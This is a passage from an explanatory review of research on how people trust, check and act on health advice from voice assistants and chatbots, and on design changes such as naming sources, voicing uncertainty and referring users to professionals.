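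People can also get a true answer to a question they didn't ask. One participant asked Google Assistant what to take for a hangover, and it read out advice from Planned Parenthood about easing cramps when taking misoprostol, a drug used in abortions. The advice included ibuprofen, so the participant decided to take a similar painkiller. The advice was reasonable for the patients it was written for, but the problem was about taking a painkiller before drinking alcohol.

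An answer can be correct but omit a warning. In seven cases, participants asked a complete question and acted on only part of the information they needed. Newer systems also leave things out. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, six chatbots answered questions about chronic cough with an average accuracy of about 80% but still overlooked important clinical information. But adding every possible warning would not solve the problem for speech. One participant in the 2018 experiment heard a correct answer that was too long to take in and acted on a fragment of it.

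False reassurance is most dangerous when it delays care. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies, advising people to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) (LLMs are large language models) highlights another result from that test. In borderline cases, the odds that the advice would change were nearly 12 times higher when the description included relatives or friends playing down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 4 to 37. Families often play down symptoms, and somebody who repeats "my husband thinks it's indigestion" may be asking because they doubt it.

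Many people use chatbots when deciding whether to seek care, so advice that isn't urgent enough could delay it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll from this year in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional. Advice that is too urgent can also do harm, such as by prompting an unnecessary trip to hospital.

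### How wording and prior beliefs affect an answer's credibility

*Hey Alexa, What do You Know About the COVID-19 Vaccine?* (Sharevski, Slowinski and colleagues, 2021) tested how the wording of Alexa's answers affected people's judgement of their accuracy. In January and February 2021, 210 Americans who had used Alexa listened to recordings of it answering six questions about Covid-19 vaccines. One group heard official information and the other heard altered versions.

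Listeners rated the altered answers as less accurate on three topics: who would get the vaccine first, its long-term effects, and how it had been tested. Ratings did not differ reliably on safety, immediate side effects or the chance of catching Covid-19 after vaccination. The researchers take the lower ratings as evidence that altered answers can mislead people. But listeners who rated an altered answer as less accurate may have noticed that something was wrong with it, rather than been misled. The answer about side effects was a long list, and the researchers suggest that listeners remembered the two or three symptoms they recognised, which would fit the difficulty of remembering speech.

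People's existing beliefs also affected how accurate they found the answers. Among participants who heard the altered answers, those who were hesitant about vaccination found a pessimistic answer about protection more accurate than those who wanted the vaccine did. Those who wanted the vaccine found a reassuring answer about safety more accurate than the hesitant participants did. People are also least likely to check an answer that agrees with them, so the hesitant participants would probably have left the pessimistic answer unchecked. However, the researchers asked about vaccination only after participants had heard the answers, which may have influenced what they said.

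Voice assistants can also change people's minds. NJIT reports that in the experiment with assistants whose personality resembled the user's, 38% of the participants who had decided against a Covid-19 vaccine changed their minds. They were also more critical of the information they received. Neither study shows whether anyone then got vaccinated.

### Following advice without checking it

A small survey from May 2024 gives some evidence of what people do outside a laboratory. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people in several countries where they had looked for health information in the past year. Only 24 had asked an assistant such as Siri, Alexa or Google Home, all still of the older kind, and half of those 24 people had asked about medicines.

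Ten of the 24 people who used voice assistants said they had followed the advice. Three said they had cross-checked it, two with their own doctor and one on a health forum, so at least seven followed the advice without checking it. Among the 291 people who used search engines, 63% had followed what they found and about half had cross-checked it.

People who asked voice assistants checked the answers less than people who used search engines, but they also acted on them less. The lower rate of checking supports the view that people are too trusting, or that checking a spoken answer is too much trouble, while the lower rate of acting supports the view that people are selective. With only 24 people, both differences are very uncertain. People also probably use search engines far more often, which gives them more chances in a year to check or act on an answer.

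### A large trial with typed chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios as if they were ill at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some typed questions to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

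When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time and the right course of action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%. They were no better at choosing what to do than people without a model, and worse at naming a condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

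The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out important details. One person with the symptoms of gallstones never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. The replies typically listed two or more conditions, only about a third of them right, and participants were hardly any better than chance at picking the right ones.

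In one example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. Even so, the other symptoms should have prompted the model to ask how the headache began.

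People who used GPT-4o made no better decisions than those without a model, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. This is fairly direct evidence of over-trust. Two participants also talked about the model as if it were a person when explaining their choices, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models are now two years old, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But a model that names the right condition 95% of the time from a full description can improve only slightly on that measure. Most of the possible gains are in getting people to give a full description and in making the answer clear. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports work on chatbots that prompt users for missing context, but only in text.

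Speech could make these problems better or worse. Talking takes less effort than typing, so people might say more about their symptoms. But typing gives people time to notice what they have left out. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of 15 chatbot users, six worried about omitting something important, and participants weighed their words before pressing enter. Four drew on questions that doctors had asked them. Someone talking to a smart speaker has no draft to reread, and pausing to think may cut the question off.

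### Looking for actual harm

These experiments measured what people said they would do about imaginary illnesses. None documents an injury from a spoken answer, but none was designed to look for one. Much of the research on chatbots doesn't measure harm either. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which experts and laypeople both judged only 31% of ChatGPT's answers to incomplete health questions correct, and notes that the study did not measure misdiagnosis or delayed treatment.

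Research on real patients hardly covers voice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, included four studies of tools that advise patients where to seek care. All four tools followed fixed rules, and patients used them on a website, tablet or phone screen. A larger study of an online symptom checker, *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, covered 116,890 sessions in 2025 and recorded the care people intended to seek, which may differ from the care they sought.

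Cases of harm would also be hard to trace. Suppose a man asks his speaker whether tightness in his chest can wait until morning, hears that it is probably indigestion, and goes to bed. If he has a heart attack, the hospital may record that he arrived late but not why, and his family may not know that he asked. The speaker's history might contain the question, but someone would have to think to check it. Cases in which the speaker told someone to call an ambulance would be just as hard to trace.

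### People who cannot easily read or reach a doctor

Without a voice assistant, some people would get no answer to a health question. Kaitiaki lists the obstacles that keep older people from finding reliable health information online, including complicated passwords, small type and the fear of damaging the device. A speaker avoids most of these once somebody has set it up. The older adults in Pradhan and colleagues' study seldom used computers, but six of the seven asked Alexa about health.

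People without an assistant make mistakes too. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites earlier studies in which laypeople correctly judged where to seek care 47% to 62% of the time. The paper also reports that a digital symptom checker correctly assessed the urgency of 91% of real cases that had originally been assigned the wrong level. A tool that asks structured questions can therefore give good advice even on difficult cases, although a general voice assistant wasn't tested and might perform differently.

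How much an assistant helps depends heavily on what its users would have done without it. Suppose an assistant recognises half of all emergencies, tells everyone else to wait, and has its advice followed every time. Of 100 people with an emergency who would otherwise have stayed at home, 50 now go to hospital. But of 100 who would otherwise have called an ambulance, 50 are now in more danger because they wait.

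Someone who lives hours from a clinic may be more like the people who would have stayed at home, but the studies provide little evidence about such users. Bickmore and colleagues admitted only native English speakers, because the assistants had so much trouble understanding non-native speakers in a pilot, and 52 of their 54 participants had adequate health literacy. Everyone in the British trial could read and type well enough to complete an online study. People who find reading difficult may gain more from a spoken answer than these participants did, but they may also find it harder to check a doubtful one.

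An assistant can help people prepare for a doctor's appointment rather than replace it, and the doctor can then correct the assistant's mistakes. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a study offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health app, which compared a basic chatbot with two versions of an assistant that helped people prepare for a medical appointment. People who used the preparation assistants were more likely to feel ready for the visit and confident about what to ask. Clinicians gave all three systems similarly high ratings for medical safety. Participants answered the survey straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether their appointments went any better.

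## Whether changes in design lead people to check answers

If people leave spoken answers unchecked because a voice assistant gives them nothing to check, they should check more once it offers a source, a warning or a second answer. If they believe it out of habit, they will mostly ignore these additions. Most tests of these changes used text rather than speech, and many measured how people rated an answer, not whether they checked it.

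### When a search is one click away

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a typed chatbot with a web search button below it. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The chatbot's answer appeared automatically and was wrong on three of the questions. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened before they chose an answer.

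Most people opened ordinary web pages either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Whether the chatbot was right made no clear difference to whether they checked. People checked less if they generally trusted chatbots, and more if they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

Everyone had the same button, so the design can't explain why some people checked everything and others nothing. That suggests the difference came from habit, or at least from a settled attitude to chatbots. But 82 of the 199 participants checked every answer, which is surely a far higher share than among people talking to a kitchen speaker, so making the search easy probably helped too. It is hard to say how much, because no group went without the button. Participants also earned a small bonus for accuracy and knew that the extension was recording them, which may have led them to check more.

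The chatbot gave links with its answers, but the pages it linked to made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. Those who wanted to check preferred to search for themselves, which is sensible, since a page the chatbot picked may contain the same mistake. Consulting another AI system was associated with more correct answers, but visiting ordinary websites was not, possibly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which search results are often misleading. A question such as how long rice keeps should be easier to look up.

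### Links and text on a screen

The best evidence that an answer's form affects how much people rely on it comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and written answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Each person saw some answers with clickable sources and some without, so differences in people's habits can't explain the result. People relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones when the answers had sources.

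When Theta gave supporting details for its answer, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. The exceptions were a few wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, which people relied on less. Listeners are worse than readers at catching contradictions, so contradictions in a long spoken explanation may do less to reduce reliance on wrong answers.

Many people don't open the links, though. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 38 of the 57 people who used a typed health chatbot never clicked on one. Four people visited source pages more than 20 times each, making at least two-fifths of all the visits, based on the paper's averages. One participant was satisfied because the chatbot "also pasted source links", but had not double-checked the answer. Another said that the point of a chatbot was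 to get information in one place.

Links can therefore reassure people who never open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources still reduced reliance on wrong answers overall, and Degachi and colleagues note that people in that experiment did better when they clicked. People who click may be more careful anyway, but a minority who opened the links probably accounted for much of the benefit.

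Some people also see a link as a danger. Kang and Rau (2025), in *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses*, tested voice assistants, secretly controlled by a researcher, that responded with every combination of pictures, text and links. The participants were children aged 6 to 11, younger adults aged 22 to 59, and older adults aged 66 to 79, with 100 in each group. The younger adults trusted every form of response. Older adults trusted pictures and text more but were wary of links because of online scams. Children distrusted links largely because their parents had warned them.

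Combining text with a link lowered the children's trust further. Adding a link to encourage checking could therefore make children trust an answer less without making them more likely to check it. Kang and Rau measured trust, so their results don't show who would have followed a link. A line of plain text naming the organisation might suit people who sensibly avoid clicking on links.

Google's new "Sources" option on some smart displays works like these links. People can reread an answer in ChatGPT's live transcript, but they can't tell from the transcript alone whether the answer is true.

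### Naming the source aloud

A voice assistant can say, "Three to four days, according to the food safety agency." Naming the source adds about two seconds to the answer and lets the listener judge the source or look it up.

People seem to listen for the source's name. *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Text and Audio Search Interfaces* (Vtyurina, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 36 people at a Canadian university compared search results, some on a screen and some read aloud by a synthetic voice. Thirty-two said they paid attention to the source when judging a result. Twenty-nine also used the source as a label when they talked about results afterwards, such as "the NASA one". Such labels are useful for checking because a listener needs some way to say which answer they want to hear more about.

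How the assistant says a source's name matters. In this study the voice read out web addresses, and one participant, when asked about them, replied, "Was there a URL there?" Others found addresses with abbreviations hard to follow or irritating, and wanted to hear just "Wikipedia", without the dots and the letters in front.

The researchers had asked these people to pick the most useful results, which gave them a reason to notice sources that someone making dinner doesn't have. They also could not open any pages. Gaiser and Utz likewise found that naming a weak source lowered an answer's credibility, but they measured ratings rather than whether people checked the answer. No one seems to have tested whether people look up an answer more often after hearing where it came from. Hearing a familiar source could even make them less likely to check, and the assistant can name the wrong source,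 as Alexa did when it attributed false claims to Full Fact.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

People who are unsure of a fact usually show it in their words or voice. *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021) reports that the older Alexa instead gave wrong answers in the same definite tone as right ones, so people took longer to realise something had gone wrong. The paper suggests matching the assistant's tone to its confidence. When asked about the rice, the assistant might say, "I think it's three to four days, but I'm not certain."

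Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *Voicing Uncertainty*, tested a related question with weather forecasts. They asked 218 Americans to decide, on 12 imaginary evenings, whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $3,000, so the rational choice was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. One group saw a chart of likely temperatures. The others saw the chart without its scale and either read the forecast or heard it in one of six synthetic voices.

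The forecast was full of phrases such as "might be around" and "could potentially". In the spoken version, the voice slowed down and dropped slightly in pitch on these words, as a hesitant person's might. Listeners still made fewer rational decisions than readers. They took too many risks and salted too often when there was little need. Yet their confidence averaged 85.5 on a scale from 50 to 100, compared with 82.4 for readers. They did not rate the forecast as significantly more trustworthy than readers did.

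We can't tell whether the hedging helped, because nobody heard a forecast without it. Listeners may also have forgotten some of the numbers, since the forecasts contained about half a dozen, people played most forecasts only once, and only 12 people wrote the numbers down. A short "I'm not certain" after a single figure would be much easier to take in. But the experiment suggests that careful wording and a hesitant tone are not enough to make listeners as cautious as they should be.

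People may also struggle to tell a good warning from a faulty one. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) showed 160 people written answers, some with notes on the source, the system's confidence and the answer's limitations. Some of these notes were deliberately faulty. People noticed when the stated confidence differed from their own, but not when the stated limitations had nothing to do with the answer. Whether the notes appeared as text or graphics made no clear difference.

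Faulty notes lowered people's ratings of how useful the answers were, while those ratings hardly depended on the quality of the answers. The study did not measure whether people checked the answers, but it shows a risk in having an assistant comment on its own reliability, since people may judge the comment and overlook the answer.

Stated uncertainty also has to be accurate. A model that often guesses when it lacks the facts may hedge on the wrong answers. If it adds "but I could be wrong" to every reply, listeners can't tell which replies to doubt and will probably soon stop noticing the words. Degachi and colleagues cite research in which disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations did not change users' trust, although a less assertive style could.

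### Giving more than one answer

A voice assistant could also read out what several sources say, as a page of search results does, but people don't seem to like this. In *Presenting Web Search Results over a Speech-Only Channel with Minimal Cognitive Load* (Versteeg and Hauff, 2020), a student project at Delft University of Technology, 21 people asked three voice assistants about tunnel disasters or the Hubble telescope. One assistant gave a short answer from a single source, another gave a single-source answer as questions and answers, and the third combined several sources.

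On a scale of 0 to 100, the short answer averaged 53, the question-and-answer version 49 and the combined answer 39. The combined answers were about five times as long as the short ones and often took most of a minute to read out, so people may have disliked the length rather than the variety. Shorter combined answers also seemed unpopular, but there were only five of them.

The quality of the answers affected ratings more than the number of sources did. By the individual scores in the paper, when nothing distracted the participants, short answers that the researchers had written in advance averaged about 66, and short answers from a live web search averaged 37. For combined answers, the averages were 52 and 31. So people rated combined answers written in advance well above short ones from a live search.

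Versteeg and Hauff suggest giving one answer by default and several only when the assistant is unsure it has found a relevant result. This seems a good compromise. For the rice, the longer reply might be, "Most sites say three to four days, but one health service says one day." This takes a few more seconds, but the listener learns about the disagreement without having to ask.

People who hear several results can compare them reasonably well. Vtyurina and colleagues asked people to pick the most useful of five results, in the laboratory study and in a larger one online. Listeners chose Google's top result about as often as readers did, but found the task much harder. In the laboratory, the typical rating for mental effort was 55 out of 100 for listening and 32.5 for reading, and frustration was 40 for listening and 20 for reading. A typical clip lasted 16 seconds, so hearing all five took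 well over a minute.

A second answer could also introduce its own bias. Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search*, cite earlier work in which listeners paid most attention to the first and last of several spoken responses. They planned an experiment in which 400 people would each hear four short passages on a topic such as keeping zoos, varying in order and in the proportion for and against. They would measure whether people's opinions changed and whether people noticed that they had heard different views.

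There is little other evidence. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) reviewed research on bias in how people search for information and found that hardly any of it dealt with voice. In web search, researchers can use click records to see who looked at both sides. A smart speaker leaves no such record, since a person may not be listening when it reads out an opposing view.

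### Letting the user ask for a check

Another possibility is a command such as "check that", which would make the assistant run a new search and say whether another source agrees. Only people who used the command would hear the result, so it wouldn't irritate everyone else with longer answers. It would also let people check an answer without finding a phone.

The command works only if people use it, as Gaiser warned in IWM's report on her thesis. No one seems to have published an experiment with a spoken version. The nearest equivalent is the search button in Yazan and colleagues' study, which suggests that many people would use the command often and many others never would. Those who never would include the people who trust the assistant most, who are presumably the most likely to believe its mistakes.

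The assistant could offer to check its answer by asking, "Shall I see whether another source agrees?" This would reach people who never think to ask for a check. If the assistant offered this after every weather report, most households would soon try to turn the feature off. The offer makes more sense when the question is about a medicine or when the assistant's search has turned up conflicting pages.

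### Changing the assistant's manner

Changing a voice assistant's personality might affect how critically people listen, even if the answer stays the same. The study from New Jersey and Penn State found such an effect, though in an unexpected direction. Its participants heard a voice assistant give false information about Covid-19 vaccines. Some had chosen the assistant's voice from five personalities. Others believed the researchers had matched the personality to them, but it was random.

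Of the 108 unvaccinated people, 41 said afterwards that they would get the vaccine, and 25 of those 41 had heard an assistant whose personality resembled theirs. According to NJIT, half of the unvaccinated people with a matching assistant changed their minds. If that half is the same 25 people, about 50 people had a match, and 16 of the other 58 (28%) changed their minds.

Sundar, one of the researchers, had expected people to believe false information more readily from an assistant like themselves. The study found the opposite, which he explains by saying that they thought about the message more carefully and so noticed it was trying to persuade them. He also said that others should repeat the study before anyone applies it. This caution is wise because the finding rests on what about a hundred people said they would do, and the study did not record whether anyone looked up the claims.

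Two experiments with typed chatbots did record checking, with different results. Degachi and colleagues gave their health chatbot either a friendly or a scientific manner, and people visited more source pages with the friendly one. However, a handful of heavy users could have produced that difference, and the manner alone did not clearly affect how many links people clicked. It also had no effect on how far people relied on the answers or how many questions they got right. In Yazan and colleagues' larger experiment, a warm chatbot with emojis did not make people check more or less than a neutral one, but people agreed with the warm one more often when it was wrong.

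A friendlier voice is therefore a poor way to get people to check answers. There is little reason to expect Amazon's personality styles for Alexa+ to make anyone more careful.

### Declining and sending people to a professional

For some health questions, the safest reply is to decline and say who can help. How the assistant declines also matters. In Bickmore and colleagues' experiment, one participant assumed ginseng was safe when Alexa had no answer. That person might have decided differently after hearing, "I can't tell you whether ginseng is safe with Coumadin. Please ask a pharmacist before you take it." This reply makes clear that the question is still open and gives the person a next step.

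An assistant that did this for every health question would be tiresome and not much use, because people don't need a pharmacist to tell them how many bones are in the hand. *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (Abercrombie and Rieser, 2022) therefore proposes grading medical questions by how serious they are, and replies by the kind of risk they pose. An assistant could then answer the question about bones, add a caution to its answer about a mild rash, and tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

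Abercrombie and Rieser had online workers and medical experts grade a set of questions and replies. Individual workers were unreliable at judging how serious a question was. Their combined judgements agreed better with the experts' on which questions were medical and what risks the replies posed. Software could learn to do the grading, but the researchers urge caution because its mistakes could be very serious.

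Even accurate grading would produce many unnecessary warnings. Suppose people ask an assistant 1,000 health questions, of which 20 are urgent. If the software recognises 90% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will miss two urgent questions and give 67 warnings, 18 that people need and 49 that they don't. Nearly three-quarters of the warnings will be false alarms, and a household that has heard several might well ignore the next one. Less sensitive software would give fewer false alarms but miss more emergencies.

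The seriousness of a question is also harder to judge when people describe only part of the problem. "Can I take ibuprofen?" is a routine question for most people but a serious one for someone with kidney disease, so the assistant may have to ask about the person's health first. A referral also has to convey the right urgency, and ChatGPT Health's advice in emergencies often didn't.

Companies may also hesitate to refer people elsewhere because it can make their product look worse. Degachi and colleagues cite a study in which people were less likely to describe an assistant as competent when it referred to health professionals at a local hospital. When an assistant can't answer a question safely, users may be better off thinking it less competent. But the outcome that matters is whether they then call a pharmacist, and researchers would have to follow people after the conversation ends to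 find that out.
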